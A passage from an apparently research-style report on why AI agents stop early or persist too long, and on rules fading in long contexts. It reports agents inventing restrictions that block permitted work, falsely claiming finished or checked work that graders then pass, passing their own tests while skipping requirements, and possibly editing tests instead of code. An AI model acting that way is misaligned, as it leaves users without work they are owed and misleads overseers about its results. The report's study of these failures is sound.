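Another GLM-5.2 agent had to estimate the greenhouse gas emissions of argan oil production. It searched for the energy used in extraction but found no figure, and the most relevant paper was behind a paywall. The agent then used figures for rapeseed and coconut instead, without trying the standard databases of environmental data. It disclosed the substitution, but it had barely looked for data on argan oil.

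The judge found searches that ended too early in 54.9% of the 800 runs. This rate depends heavily on the judge's standard for a complete search, because a reviewer can almost always name another source to check. A missing results file is much stronger evidence that a run stopped early.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started each task from two saved states, one with enough evidence to finish and one missing evidence that the agent could still get. The agent could then make up to four more decisions and three more tool calls. With the study's comparison controller, 40 of the 66 runs that started with missing evidence ended without the necessary evidence.

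That is 61% of the runs in which the agent could still have continued. The researchers created the gaps deliberately and allowed only a few more steps, so the rate may not apply to ordinary work.

### Waiting for an answer that nobody can give

In another AutoResearch run, Qwen3.7-max started a forecasting job in the background. It said it would check the results when they were ready and asked, "What would you like me to focus on next?" No user was there to reply. The harness treated the message as the end of the run and killed the job, which left the agent with no result.

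Fei and colleagues classify this as a failure to interact with the environment, not as premature termination. The agent misunderstood its environment, but it also stopped before finishing the task when it could have continued. A count based only on their "premature termination" label would miss this case.

Agents also stop for clarification when the user is present but unclear. In *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) wrote 234 tool-use tasks for a cooperative user, rewrote each in six ways, and tested 19 models on all the versions. In the rewrites, the user left out details, added irrelevant information, invented parameters, changed goals, made contradictory demands or became hostile.

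Missing details reduced task completion the most. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, completed 44.0% of tasks with the cooperative user but only 24.8% when the user left out details. Yang and colleagues had a language model analyse the failures of four models, and a significant group of these failures involved premature termination and partial completion. When a request was unclear, agents often stopped and relied on the user to clarify it instead of inferring the missing detail.

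The agent should not have needed to ask the user anything in these tasks, because the researchers checked that the missing details could be inferred from the conversation. But they also wrote the user's messages in advance, an average of only 1.69 per task, so an agent that asked a question might not get a relevant answer. If a real user had been there to answer, some of these failures might have been only short delays.

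The most common failure in the same analysis was calling tools in the wrong order, often changing data before looking up the necessary information. Telling an agent to ask fewer questions could therefore prevent some early stops but make this more common error worse.

### Conditions that the agent invents

An agent may also wait for something that the task never required. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated personal assistants. Each of eight simulations covers 60 days of someone's life and contains 24 problems, such as an insurer's claim that a premium is unpaid, that the assistant must find and resolve before a deadline. The assistant reads records, contacts people, asks for approval and saves notes for later days.

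Six systems each attempted every simulation three times, for 576 attempts per system. Zhang and colleagues classified 1,936 failed attempts by their main problem, after setting aside 160 that normal limits such as quotas could explain. In 18.9% of the classified failures, the main problem was a restriction the agent had imposed on itself. The last column of the table converts shares of classified failures into approximate shares of all attempts.

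| System | Problems resolved | Self-imposed restrictions, share of classified failures | Same, share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro, in Codex | 61.6% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48.3% | 20.6% | 10.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 35.8% | 29.8% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 9.3% | 5.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 22.3% | 14.4% |

Systems with fewer self-imposed restrictions do not always resolve more problems. Gemini had fewer than Claude Fable and Qwen but resolved fewer problems, because it more often failed to recognise the problem. Astra ran in a different harness from the other five systems, which may partly explain its low rate of self-imposed restrictions. The cause was also unclear in 38.9% of Astra's failures, compared with 21.3% for all systems combined.

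One Qwen run shows how such a restriction can persist. On day 19, the agent's request for a rent review was rejected because the evidence did not match the required procedure. The agent guessed that another record was missing, though the rejection had not mentioned one, and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". On day 24, it reported that it had not retried because no such entry had arrived.

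The agent stopped working on one problem, although the simulation continued to day 60. For that problem, the effect was the same as an early exit. The saved note made the mistake harder to correct because the agent later treated its own guess as a condition for acting.

In 49.5% of the benchmark's 2,096 failed attempts, the agent had obtained all the main facts before the deadline, so lack of information does not explain these failures. An agent can have the facts without understanding them, but even in the 289 attempts in which Grok identified the problem correctly and in time, it failed to take a qualifying action in 128.

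### Exiting without checking the work

Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs*, examined failures of agents that work through the command line. Three of the researchers each read 20 failed trajectories. They used their findings to write instructions for an LLM agent, which then sorted all the failed trajectories into six categories.

| Category | Share of failures | What the agent does |
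|---|---|---|
| Partial implementation | 42.2% | Passes tests that it wrote itself, but skips part of the instructions |
| Too much trust in quick checks | 29.5% | Tries a few easy examples and misses edge cases |
| Premature termination | 12.9% | Finishes writing the code and exits without any check |
| Invented commands or options | 7.0% | Repeatedly calls modules or options that do not exist |
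| Repeated debugging | 5.1% | Repeats nearly the same command at least ten times until the budget runs out |
| Explaining away errors | 3.3% | Sees failing tests, dismisses them as old or unreliable, and finishes anyway |

The 12.9% covers only agents that exited without any verification. Agents that skip part of the instructions also end the run before meeting the task's requirements, and counting them raises the share to 55.1%. Adding those that made superficial checks or dismissed errors raises it to 87.9%.

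The broadest figure probably includes too much, because a program that fails on an unusual input may contain a mistake even though the agent followed every instruction about how to work. The 55.1% is closer to this report's definition, but the right figure depends on how many of the missed edge cases the instructions mentioned. All these percentages are shares of failures, not of all runs. Fan and colleagues do not name the model in this analysis, so readers cannot attribute the results to a particular system.

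Requiring agents to run tests may not be enough. In the largest category, the agents had run tests and passed all of them, but they had written the tests themselves. An agent that overlooks a requirement while coding can easily overlook it again while testing.

### Admitting that the work is incomplete

Sometimes the agent stops and reports what is left to do. This can be the right outcome, for instance if the remaining step needs a password that only the user has. Stopping is puzzling when the agent could have done the rest itself.

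In one AutoResearch run, the agent compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy needed to heat and cool buildings. It reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower, but the neural network had barely learned anything, explaining only 7.6% of the variation in the data. The agent itself noted that more than 60% was typical.

In its review, the agent wrote that the comparison was almost certainly broken and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable." It could have retrained the network or added a simple baseline, which was a small change, but it did neither. The report's abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

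In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), Fei and colleagues found that the agent identified a severe flaw but delivered the work without fixing it. This was the most common failure in the benchmark. Many of these agents had completed every stage, so the figure does not measure early stopping. Human researchers also publish work with unresolved limitations, so the rate depends on which flaws the judge considered severe and fixable.

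If an agent admits that its work has a gap, ignorance of the gap cannot explain why it leaves the work unfinished. Under an implicit termination rule, however, the agent might notice the gap only while writing the message that ends the run. This exception does not apply to the forecasting agent, because its review was a stage of the task and came before the final report.

### Why an agent might stop at a known gap

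One possible reason agents stop early is the turn-taking habit they learn in chat training, which may also lead them to announce an action and then stop. Both Qwen3.7-max messages fit this explanation, since the agent waited for an instruction in one and asked for an instruction in the other.

*Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) analysed runs on AutoLab and FrontierSWE, two benchmarks that let agents submit work for grading and then keep improving it. On AutoLab, the agent itself ended 65.6% of runs, after using a median of 32% of the budget. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit, after a median of 53% of that time.

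Agents tended to stop soon after a submission, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, the submission just before a stop was a new best in 26% of cases, compared with 47% for the other submissions in the same runs. On FrontierSWE, the figures were 30% and 44%. Submitting may therefore prompt the agent to stop, or the agent may decide to stop first and then submit what it has.

An agent may also stop because it expects to run out of time or tokens, even when plenty remain. The AutoLab runs offer little evidence that worries about time cause early stopping. Only 3.4% of the final messages in runs that the agent ended mentioned time, and agents checked the clock in only 10.1% of all runs. But agents do not always report why they stop, and these figures do not rule out concern about tokens or a growing context, which later sections discuss.

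The AutoResearch runs had fixed limits on time and tokens. Fei and colleagues did not compare failures with the remaining budget, so they cannot rule out these limits as a cause. The limits are unlikely to explain the run that ended after 65 seconds.

An agent might also stop because it expects to fail. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. The classifiers could predict from the first round of a run whether the agent would eventually fail. The activations therefore contain early information about likely failure, but this does not show that the model uses that information when it stops.

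*Long-Horizon Scaling* gives some evidence against this explanation. If agents stopped because they were doing badly, they should have stopped more often when their scores were low, but an agent's current score did not predict when it would stop. However, the current score is only a rough guide to expected success, because an agent with a low score may still have an obvious improvement to make.

The evidence for caution comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, who gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade it to contact the people involved in a problem. They either left the note unchanged, reworded it without changing its meaning, or corrected it to let the agent ask questions but not make commitments. They ran 60 trials of each version across six situations.

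The agent made a permitted inquiry in 5 trials with the original note, 8 with the reworded note and all 60 with the corrected one. In 360 control trials with a real ban on contact, it never tried to contact anyone, so it was not simply ignoring rules after the correction.

A false rule can therefore stop an agent that would otherwise act. But the researchers wrote this rule, so the experiment does not show how often agents invent such rules or why. Correcting the note fixed the problem, but the agent also resumed its inquiries with the false note in place when the researchers changed the order of the records and explicitly ended a temporary wait.

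No study has compared all four explanations on the same runs. A study could save many runs just before the agent stops, then resume several copies of each, telling the agent one additional fact in each copy. The fact could be that no user will reply, that most of the budget remains, that the task is known to be solvable, or that the next step is permitted. If agents usually continued only when told about the budget, the likely cause of stopping would be a belief that the budget was running out.

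Such an experiment would also need copies with a neutral message, because any new message might prompt the agent to continue. Several causes could act together. For example, the forecasting agent might have both considered its report finished and expected retraining the network to fail.

### False completion claims

When an agent claims to have finished, the user has no reason to look for missing work. To detect a false claim, someone has to compare it with the files, the tests or the original instructions. In the study by Fan and colleagues, some agents dismissed failing tests, but the failures still appeared in the log. When an agent skipped a requirement and passed its own tests, the log contained no error.

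Graders can miss these claims too. In another AutoResearch run, DeepSeek V4 Pro reported that it had checked its analysis of two historical texts by cataloguing 30 passages in one and 14 in the other. Its code contained no such catalogue, only 21 scores that the agent had assigned itself. An automatic grader that did not compare the report with the code gave the run full marks in every category.

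Fei and colleagues tested their judges against failures of all types that human experts had identified. A language model that read only the transcript found 63.5% of these failures, while an agent that could also open the files and run the code found 80.7%. This suggests that someone reading only the transcript would miss some failures, but the second judge also followed a more detailed procedure, so access to the files may not account for the whole difference.

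An admission and a false claim can appear in the same output. The forecasting agent called its result uninterpretable in the review but presented it as a finding in the abstract. A user who read only the abstract would see just the false claim, even though a program searching the whole report for admissions would find one.

A harness that resumes runs only when the agent admits a gap in its work will also miss many early stops. On AutoLab, the median run that the agent ended had used only about a third of its budget, yet 86.7% of these runs closed with a claim of completion, so such a harness would not have resumed most of them. Many of the claims were not strictly false, because open-ended tasks have no fixed end point.

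## Making agents continue, and letting them stop when they should

Developers can use the prompt to discourage an agent from stopping early, or have the harness check the work before it accepts a stop. The companies that train the models can also change how readily a model stops. Each of these measures also makes it harder for an agent to stop when it should.

### Persistence instructions

The easiest measure is an instruction in the system prompt. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* recommended three reminders for every agent prompt. The persistence reminder tells the agent to "keep going until the user's query is completely resolved" before it ends its turn. The other two tell it to look things up with its tools instead of guessing, and to plan before each tool call. OpenAI's full prompt for software repair also tells the model to make any tool call it announces.

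The three reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's internal version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, by "close to 20%". OpenAI gives no separate figure for persistence, but it found that explicit planning raised the pass rate by 4%, so the other two reminders probably account for most of the gain. It is unclear whether "close to 20%" means percentage points or a relative increase. The best prompt solved 55% of the issues, so the score without the reminders would be about 35% in the first case and about 46% in the second.

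OpenAI has since changed its advice with almost every model. The *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warned that the model might end long tasks prematurely and recommended telling it to be "extremely biased for action". In April 2026, *Using GPT-5.5* advised developers to start again from the shortest workable prompt and to add explicit stopping conditions, such as rules for when another search is justified.

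By July, GPT-5.6 was persistent enough that OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* focused on which actions should need approval. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests, leaner system prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher and used 41–66% fewer tokens. Then GPT-6 Astra again needed prompting to keep going. According to *Using GPT-6*, it asks more questions than earlier models and can stop when the user expects it to continue. OpenAI suggests prompting it to persist unless a step is clearly destructive or irreversible.

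A persistence instruction therefore corrects the behavior of one model, and a developer who changes models should test it again. Early stopping is still a problem in late 2026, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists it among the topics for Claude Haiku 5.5, in the context of long agent prompts.

In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) ran a controlled test of such an instruction on multi-turn tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark. They told gpt-5.4 to act as soon as it had enough information, and not to ask questions or refuse. Its official score rose by 23.5 percentage points on tasks with complete information, and by 13.5 and 16.0 points on two sets of tasks that, for one turn, withhold something the agent needs.

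Liu and Han then examined all 83 runs that had changed from fail to pass. About 55% of them had originally failed because the agent stopped early. It had asked a question, received the information, and then made no tool call on a later turn. The instruction also had a drawback, described below, that the official score does not measure.

### Checklists in a file

An agent told to finish everything still needs to know what "everything" includes. Knowing this is hardest in projects that span several sessions, because the agent starts each session without memory of the previous one. In tests with Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) found that an agent in a later session would often see that some features existed and declare the whole project done.

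In Anthropic's remedy, a separate first session expands the user's request into a file of requirements. For a clone of Anthropic's chat website, the file listed more than 200 features, each with a description, steps for testing it and a field that initially marked it as failing. Later sessions work through the list incrementally and record their work in a log. The file is in JSON because the model was less likely to alter or delete entries in that format than in Markdown, according to a summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*. Anthropic introduced the list, the log and the division into sessions together, so it is hard to tell how much the list contributes by itself.

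A harness can also use the list to decide whether to start the agent again. Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* describes a loop, nicknamed "Ralph Wiggum", that picks an unfinished task, has the agent do it, runs the tests and saves the change if they pass. The loop then moves to the next task and continues while any remain on the list, even if the agent reports that the project is finished.

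For work within a single session, OpenAI suggests a planning tool with a similar rule. The agent may end its turn only when it has completed each item or explicitly cancelled or deferred it with a reason. This lets the agent stop without claiming to have finished, but it could also use the rule to drop difficult work.

With both kinds of list, the agent usually marks its own items as complete, so it can still falsely claim to have finished something. A list also doesn't help with a requirement that the agent overlooked when it wrote the list.

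### A separate verifier

Agents tend to praise their own work, even when its faults are obvious to a person. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a harness in which a separate agent judges the work. A planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program in stages, and an evaluator tests each stage.

Before the generator writes code for a stage, it and the evaluator agree on the criteria for completing it. One stage had 27 criteria. After the code is written, the evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would and grades the result. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the stage fails and the generator receives a description of the faults.

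Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by asking Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games. The single agent's program seemed to meet expectations at first, but its layout wasted space and its games did not respond to input. The full harness produced a game that worked, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison used one run of each, and the planner's longer specification may explain part of the difference.

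Early versions of the evaluator found real faults in the work but then justified approving it anyway, so Anthropic had to revise the evaluator's prompt several times. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the stages and ran the evaluator at the end. The evaluator still caught unfinished work in a music program, including a recording button that captured no sound. But on tasks the newer model could do reliably alone, the evaluator only added cost.

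### Hooks that reject a stop

A stop hook is a script that the harness runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. In Claude Code, developers can use one to block the agent from stopping until a check passes, such as a test suite, so the decision no longer depends on the agent's opinion of its work. After eight consecutive blocks, Claude Code overrides the hook and ends the turn.

The limit of eight attempts matters because some checks can never pass. If an agent has an independent 30% chance of fixing a fault on each attempt, it has a 94% chance of fixing it within eight (1 − 0.7⁸). If the test needs a service that is offline, all eight attempts fail, but without a limit the agent would continue until the budget ran out.

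A hook also enforces only what its script checks. In the invented coding run, a hook that runs the tests would stop the agent from submitting while the test for old configuration files still fails. It would allow a forbidden edit to "vendor" that makes the test pass, unless the script also compares that folder with the original. The agent should not be able to edit the script or the tests it runs, because changing a test may be easier than fixing the program.

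### Training that rewards finished work

Training can make a model more persistent. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and the actions in highly rewarded attempts become more likely. If a finished task earns a reward of 1 and any other result earns 0, the model learns to keep working instead of stopping early.

The same reward gives 0 to an honest report that a task is impossible. A false completion claim earns 0 if the grader catches it and 1 if the grader misses it, so on impossible tasks this reward favours false claims over honest reports. To avoid this, training needs to include tasks where stopping or asking is correct and earns a reward.

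Rewarding an agent for correct answers also doesn't necessarily teach it when further work is useless. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested Search-R1, a search agent trained with reinforcement learning, on questions for which its search tool returned only irrelevant text. The agent searched until its budget ran out on 45% of the questions and answered from memory after one or two searches on 27%. Its chance of stopping at any given step did not rise as failed searches accumulated.

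Newer models can be less prone to stopping early even when the harness is unchanged. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, but that does not show that Anthropic trained specifically against it.

### The continue-or-stop rule

An agent should continue when

*pV* > *c* + *h*,

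where *p* is the chance that further steps will succeed, *V* is how much more success is worth than stopping now, *c* is the cost of those steps and *h* is the expected harm.

Suppose the coding agent sees one failing test and has an 80% chance of fixing it. A finished change is worth $50 more to the user than an honest report of an unfinished one. The extra steps cost $1 and have a 1% chance of causing $200 of damage. The expected gain is $40 and the expected loss is $3, so the agent should continue. If the only possible fix were a command with a 2% chance of destroying data worth $10,000, the expected harm would be $200, so the agent should stop and report.

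The rule applies only to choices among actions the user has permitted. If the user has forbidden edits to "vendor", a high expected gain does not entitle the agent to make one.

*p* should decrease with each failed attempt. Suppose a search tool is equally likely to be working or broken, and a working tool returns the needed fact on half of all calls. After *n* useless results, the chance that the tool works is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), and the chance that the next call succeeds is half of that. The next call therefore has a 5.6% chance of success after three useless results and 2.9% after four. If a correct answer is worth 1 and each call subtracts 0.05, the agent should make the fourth call and stop if it also fails.

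An agent that can answer from memory should stop searching sooner than one that can't. If a correct answer is worth 1 and the agent's memory is right 15% of the time, a successful search adds only 0.85. After three useless results, the next call has a 0.056 chance of succeeding, so it is worth 0.056 × 0.85, or about 0.047, which is less than the call costs.

Real agents rarely know these probabilities exactly, but the rule still helps identify what went wrong. An agent that persists too long may have overestimated its chance of success, or it may have judged that chance correctly and continued anyway.

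### Agents that recognise failure and continue

Zhang and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two explanations. Agents had to answer questions that combined two facts, with ten paragraphs to search and at most eight actions. The researchers controlled when the search tool failed and whether it recovered. After each result, they copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful, so that the question didn't affect the original run.

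The seven agents recognised a failing tool's results as useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of them stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one of 284 questions. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

To find out what the agents' stops depended on, the researchers compared decisions made at the same step:

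Δ = *P*(answer | every result so far judged useless) − *P*(answer | latest result judged useless, an earlier one useful).

An agent that stops because useless results have accumulated has a positive Δ, while one that stops at a fixed time has a Δ of zero. Without help, the four open-weight models had Δ values between −0.11 and −0.02.

The researchers then tried several remedies. They either wrote a stopping rule into the prompt (answer after five useless results in a row) or told the agent it had eight actions and counted them down. In another version, the harness enforced the stopping rule by letting the agent do nothing but answer. The table shows average success across six conditions, including some in which the tool worked or recovered.

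| Model | No remedy | Rule in prompt | Budget in prompt | Rule enforced | Budget in prompt and rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 32.8% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 26.7% | 31.2% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 43.9% | 46.4% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 52.6% | 58.1% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Putting the rule in the prompt hardly helped. Stating the budget worked about as well as enforcing the rule, but the three smaller models answered only on their last allowed action. With the budget doubled to 16 actions, they answered on the sixteenth and made about twice as many calls to a failing tool, but succeeded no more often. Telling the models that each call cost 0.05 did not change this. Under the enforced rule, doubling the budget did not change when the models stopped.

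A developer who cares only about accuracy within a fixed budget could therefore just state the budget. Enforcement is more useful when calls are expensive or the budget is large. A control that triggered at random steps scored only 1.1 to 2.9 points lower, so part of the benefit of enforcement comes simply from stopping.

Stronger models did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only unaided model whose decisions to stop partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it. The right threshold depends on the tool. In the main tests, tools recovered after at most three failures, but a limit of five can make an agent give up just before a tool that recovers more slowly starts working again.

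### Scoring restraint as well as action

Over-persistence also includes acting on a guess when the agent should have asked. BFCL has two groups of tasks designed to test this, in which one turn lacks a necessary detail or tool. In one task, a user asks to buy shares without naming the company. Liu and Han found that the scoring program skips this turn, so it neither rewards asking nor penalizes guessing there. The simulated user follows a fixed script, so if the agent asks a second question on a later turn, it gets no answer and fails the task.

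Every such task also exists in a complete version. Liu and Han paired the two versions and checked whether the agent tried to change anything at the relevant turn, for instance by placing an order. Looking up information did not count. The score for 223 pairs is

½ [ *P*(acts | information present) + *P*(holds back | information missing) ].

The score averages how often an agent acts on complete turns and how often it holds back on incomplete ones, so an agent that always acts or never acts scores 50%. gpt-5.4 scored 80.7%, the best of seven models, acting on 83.4% of complete turns and holding back on 78.0% of incomplete ones. It ranked sixth on the same incomplete tasks under BFCL's official scoring.

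The instruction to act did not improve this score significantly. With it, gpt-5.4 acted on more of the complete turns (97.8%) but held back on fewer of the incomplete ones (65.9%). On tasks with a missing detail, the rate at which it tried to change something anyway doubled from 11.4% to 22.8%. The agent became more willing to act in general, but no better at telling when it should.

The opposite instruction, to ask before guessing, raised gemma-4-31B-it's score by 4.5 points, because the model held back much more often on incomplete turns and only slightly more often on complete ones. But its official BFCL score fell in three of four categories. A company that tuned its agent to the official score could therefore unknowingly make the agent guess more often.

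### Quitting as a safety measure

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents become safer when their prompts allow or require them to quit. It used 144 simulated tasks involving bank accounts, medical records, door locks and other sensitive tools. The user's requests were harmless but left out something important, such as which of several people should get access to a house.

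Twelve models attempted the tasks under three conditions: an ordinary prompt, permission to quit, and explicit instructions to quit if they lacked information or could not rule out negative consequences. Another model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission alone raised safety by an average of 0.17 points. The explicit instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, but the effect varied widely.

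| Model | Safety, ordinary prompt | Safety, told when to quit | Helpfulness, ordinary prompt | Helpfulness, told when to quit | Tasks quit when told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 57.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.0% |

The small average loss of helpfulness may not carry over to ordinary work, because Bonagiri and colleagues used only tasks with something important missing, and most models had low helpfulness scores to begin with. An agent that quits 72% of such tasks might also quit many safe ones. Measuring that would require complete versions of the same tasks, as in Liu and Han's pairs. The models tested also date from 2024 and 2025.

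### When stopping is the right outcome

The case for persistence is that a user who delegates a task wants the result. If an agent stops to ask a question during an overnight run and nobody is there to answer, the run can end without a result. Agents also invent obstacles, like the Qwen assistant that waited for a record nobody had asked for. One prompt in OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 therefore tells the model not to add warnings or approval steps "due to hypothetical risk".

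Agents should sometimes stop, because some mistakes do far more harm than a delay. If an agent cannot finish without guessing or exceeding its authority, reporting that serves the user better than going ahead. In the human resources task, GPT-5.5 should have stopped when it found no valid authorisation for the dismissal.

Instructions to avoid negative consequences and instructions to ignore hypothetical risks both fail if the agent takes them literally. Almost any action might have some negative consequence, so an agent that had to rule them all out would hardly ever act, while one that ignored every hypothetical risk would miss those that matter. The two kinds of instruction differ less on irreversible actions, which OpenAI exempts from its instruction to persist.

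Stopping is justified when the agent needs something it cannot obtain by permitted means, such as a password, an approval or a fact that only the user knows. It is also justified when the task is impossible or further attempts are no longer worthwhile. Stopping is a failure when the agent had what it needed to continue, as the AutoResearch agent did when it called its own comparison uninterpretable but did not retrain the network.

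Before stopping, the agent should do the work that does not depend on the missing item. In the share-buying task, Qwen3.8-Max first checked the login, the account balance and the watchlist. It then reported that the company's symbol was missing and that it should not guess one for an irreversible trade. OpenAI similarly recommends that an agent first prepare a result for the user to review and then ask for permission.

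### What a good stop message contains

A stop message should let the user decide what to do next without reading the whole trajectory. It should contain:

- **The status of each requirement.** OpenAI suggests listing every planned item as done or as closed with a reason.
- **Evidence for the completed work.** Anthropic recommends showing the command and its output instead of asserting success.
- **The exact obstacle.** If an instruction caused the stop, OpenAI advises having the agent quote it and separate what it requires from the agent's own interpretation. This would help a user spot an invented restriction.
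- **The state of the environment,** including any half-finished change and how to undo it.
- **The smallest thing the agent needs to continue,** such as one approval or one missing value.

Suppose the coding agent finds that it can make old configuration files work only by editing the forbidden folder. It could stop with this message:

> The task is not finished. I renamed the setting in both files outside "vendor". I ran the full test suite, and one test fails because old configuration files no longer load. The code that reads them is in "vendor", which you told me not to edit, so I have not changed it. May I add one line there so that the old name still works? If not, I can undo the renaming.

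The opening sentence prevents a false completion claim, and the user can answer the question with one word.

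## How long trajectories and context overflow weaken instruction following

The coding agent could quote the rule against editing "vendor" in its stop message only because the rule was still in its context and still affected what it wrote. On a long run, either condition can fail. The rule can fade, meaning that it stays in the context window but the agent follows it less reliably as other text accumulates. It can also be removed, when the harness cuts it or replaces it with a summary that leaves it out. *Governance Decay* (2026) draws the same distinction, between rules that weaken because attention is spread over a long context and rules that compaction deletes.

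The agent edits "vendor" in both cases, so a developer has to check the exact prompt the model received at that step to tell them apart. A reminder may be enough if the rule is still in the prompt but has less influence, whereas a removed rule has to be restored from somewhere outside the conversation.

### A window that overflows at step 49

Suppose the agent's prompt contains 4,000 tokens of harness instructions and 2,000 tokens for the user's task, including the "vendor" rule. Each step adds 500 tokens for the model's reasoning and tool call and 2,000 for the result, so after *n* steps the trajectory has 6,000 + 2,500*n* tokens. A window of 128,000 tokens can hold 48 steps (126,000 tokens) but overflows at step 49 (128,500). A real harness has to act slightly earlier to leave room for the model's reply.

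What the agent still knows after that depends on the harness:

| Harness's response | The "vendor" rule | Early tool results | Next overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the oldest text | Gone by step 52 | Gone, oldest first | Every step |
| Drop the oldest text but protect the prompt | Kept word for word | Gone, oldest first | Every step |
| Clear all but the last 10 tool results | Kept word for word | Gone, but the agent can repeat the calls | Step 81 |
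| Summarise everything except the harness's instructions | Kept only if the summary includes it | Kept only if the summary includes them | Step 98 |

Truncation, which drops the oldest text, removes the first 500 tokens of the prompt at step 49 and another 2,500 at each later step. By step 52, the agent still has a detailed record of its recent work but no longer has the task statement.

Clearing tool results frees 78,000 tokens at step 49 and leaves the prompt intact. The agent's reasoning and tool calls still add 500 tokens per step, so the context window fills up at step 205 even with repeated clearing.

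The last row assumes a 3,000-token summary, which frees the most space. At step 98, the harness summarises again, drawing on the first summary. If that summary left out the "vendor" rule, the second has no source for it.

### The same tasks in larger environments

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, February 2026) tests agents on the same instructions with increasing amounts of material. Its 15 tasks include collecting exam dates from a course website and from emails into a spreadsheet. The agents use local imitations of services like Google Calendar and the shop software WooCommerce, so the researchers can add as many courses, emails or products as they want.

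The environments come in seven sizes, from 8K to 256K tokens, counting all the tool outputs an agent would need to read. Each task has five random versions at each size, which makes 75 runs per size. A script passes or fails each run by comparing the environment's final state with the correct one. The table shows the percentage of runs that passed.

| Model (context window) | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 96K | 128K | 256K |
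|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (200K) | 96.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort (400K) | 72.0 | 70.7 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (1,050K) | 64.0 | 57.3 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking (130K) | 78.7 | 80.0 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (200K) | 69.3 | 62.7 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
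| GLM-4.7 (200K) | 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 14.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (260K) | 74.7 | 56.0 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

Every model did much worse in the largest environment than in the smallest. Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 by 24 points at 8K but trailed it by only five runs at 256K.

In some of the failures, the agent didn't follow an explicit instruction. One task required the agent to record its results in an existing file without changing the column names. The agent wrote "A_conversion_pct" where the file had "A_conversion %", and the run failed although the figures shown were correct.

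Other agents became what Zeng and colleagues call "impatient" and stopped early. In one task, an agent looking for certain products in a shop with more than 200 fetched the first 100, found no match and concluded that there was none. The tool-use figures fit this pattern. GPT-5.2 made an average of 45.5 calls at 96K and 42.4 at 256K, although the environment had grown by more than two and a half times. MiniMax-M2.1 read less as the environment grew, with its tool output falling from about 81,000 tokens at 128K to 53,000 at 256K.

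Some of the failures do not concern instructions. One agent read a vibration value of 1.61 but later entered it in its code as 2.46, and another ignored the exams announced by email. Zeng and colleagues give examples of these types of failure but do not count them, so the decline in the table measures overall reliability rather than instruction following alone.

### Whether the prompt survived truncation

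When a trajectory exceeded the model's context window, Zeng and colleagues kept the most recent tokens and cut the rest. Taken literally, this procedure deletes the task prompt first, and they mention no exception for it. Without the prompt, an agent could not know which column names to use, so losing it might explain part of the decline.

Context overflow cannot explain most of the decline for the models with large windows. Gemini 3 Flash's runs at 256K averaged about 142,000 tokens, less than 14% of its window, yet its success rate had fallen from 64.0% to 17.3%. GPT-5.2's runs averaged about 158,000 tokens in a 400,000-token window. A few unusually long runs may have overflowed, but in a typical run the whole prompt was still in context.

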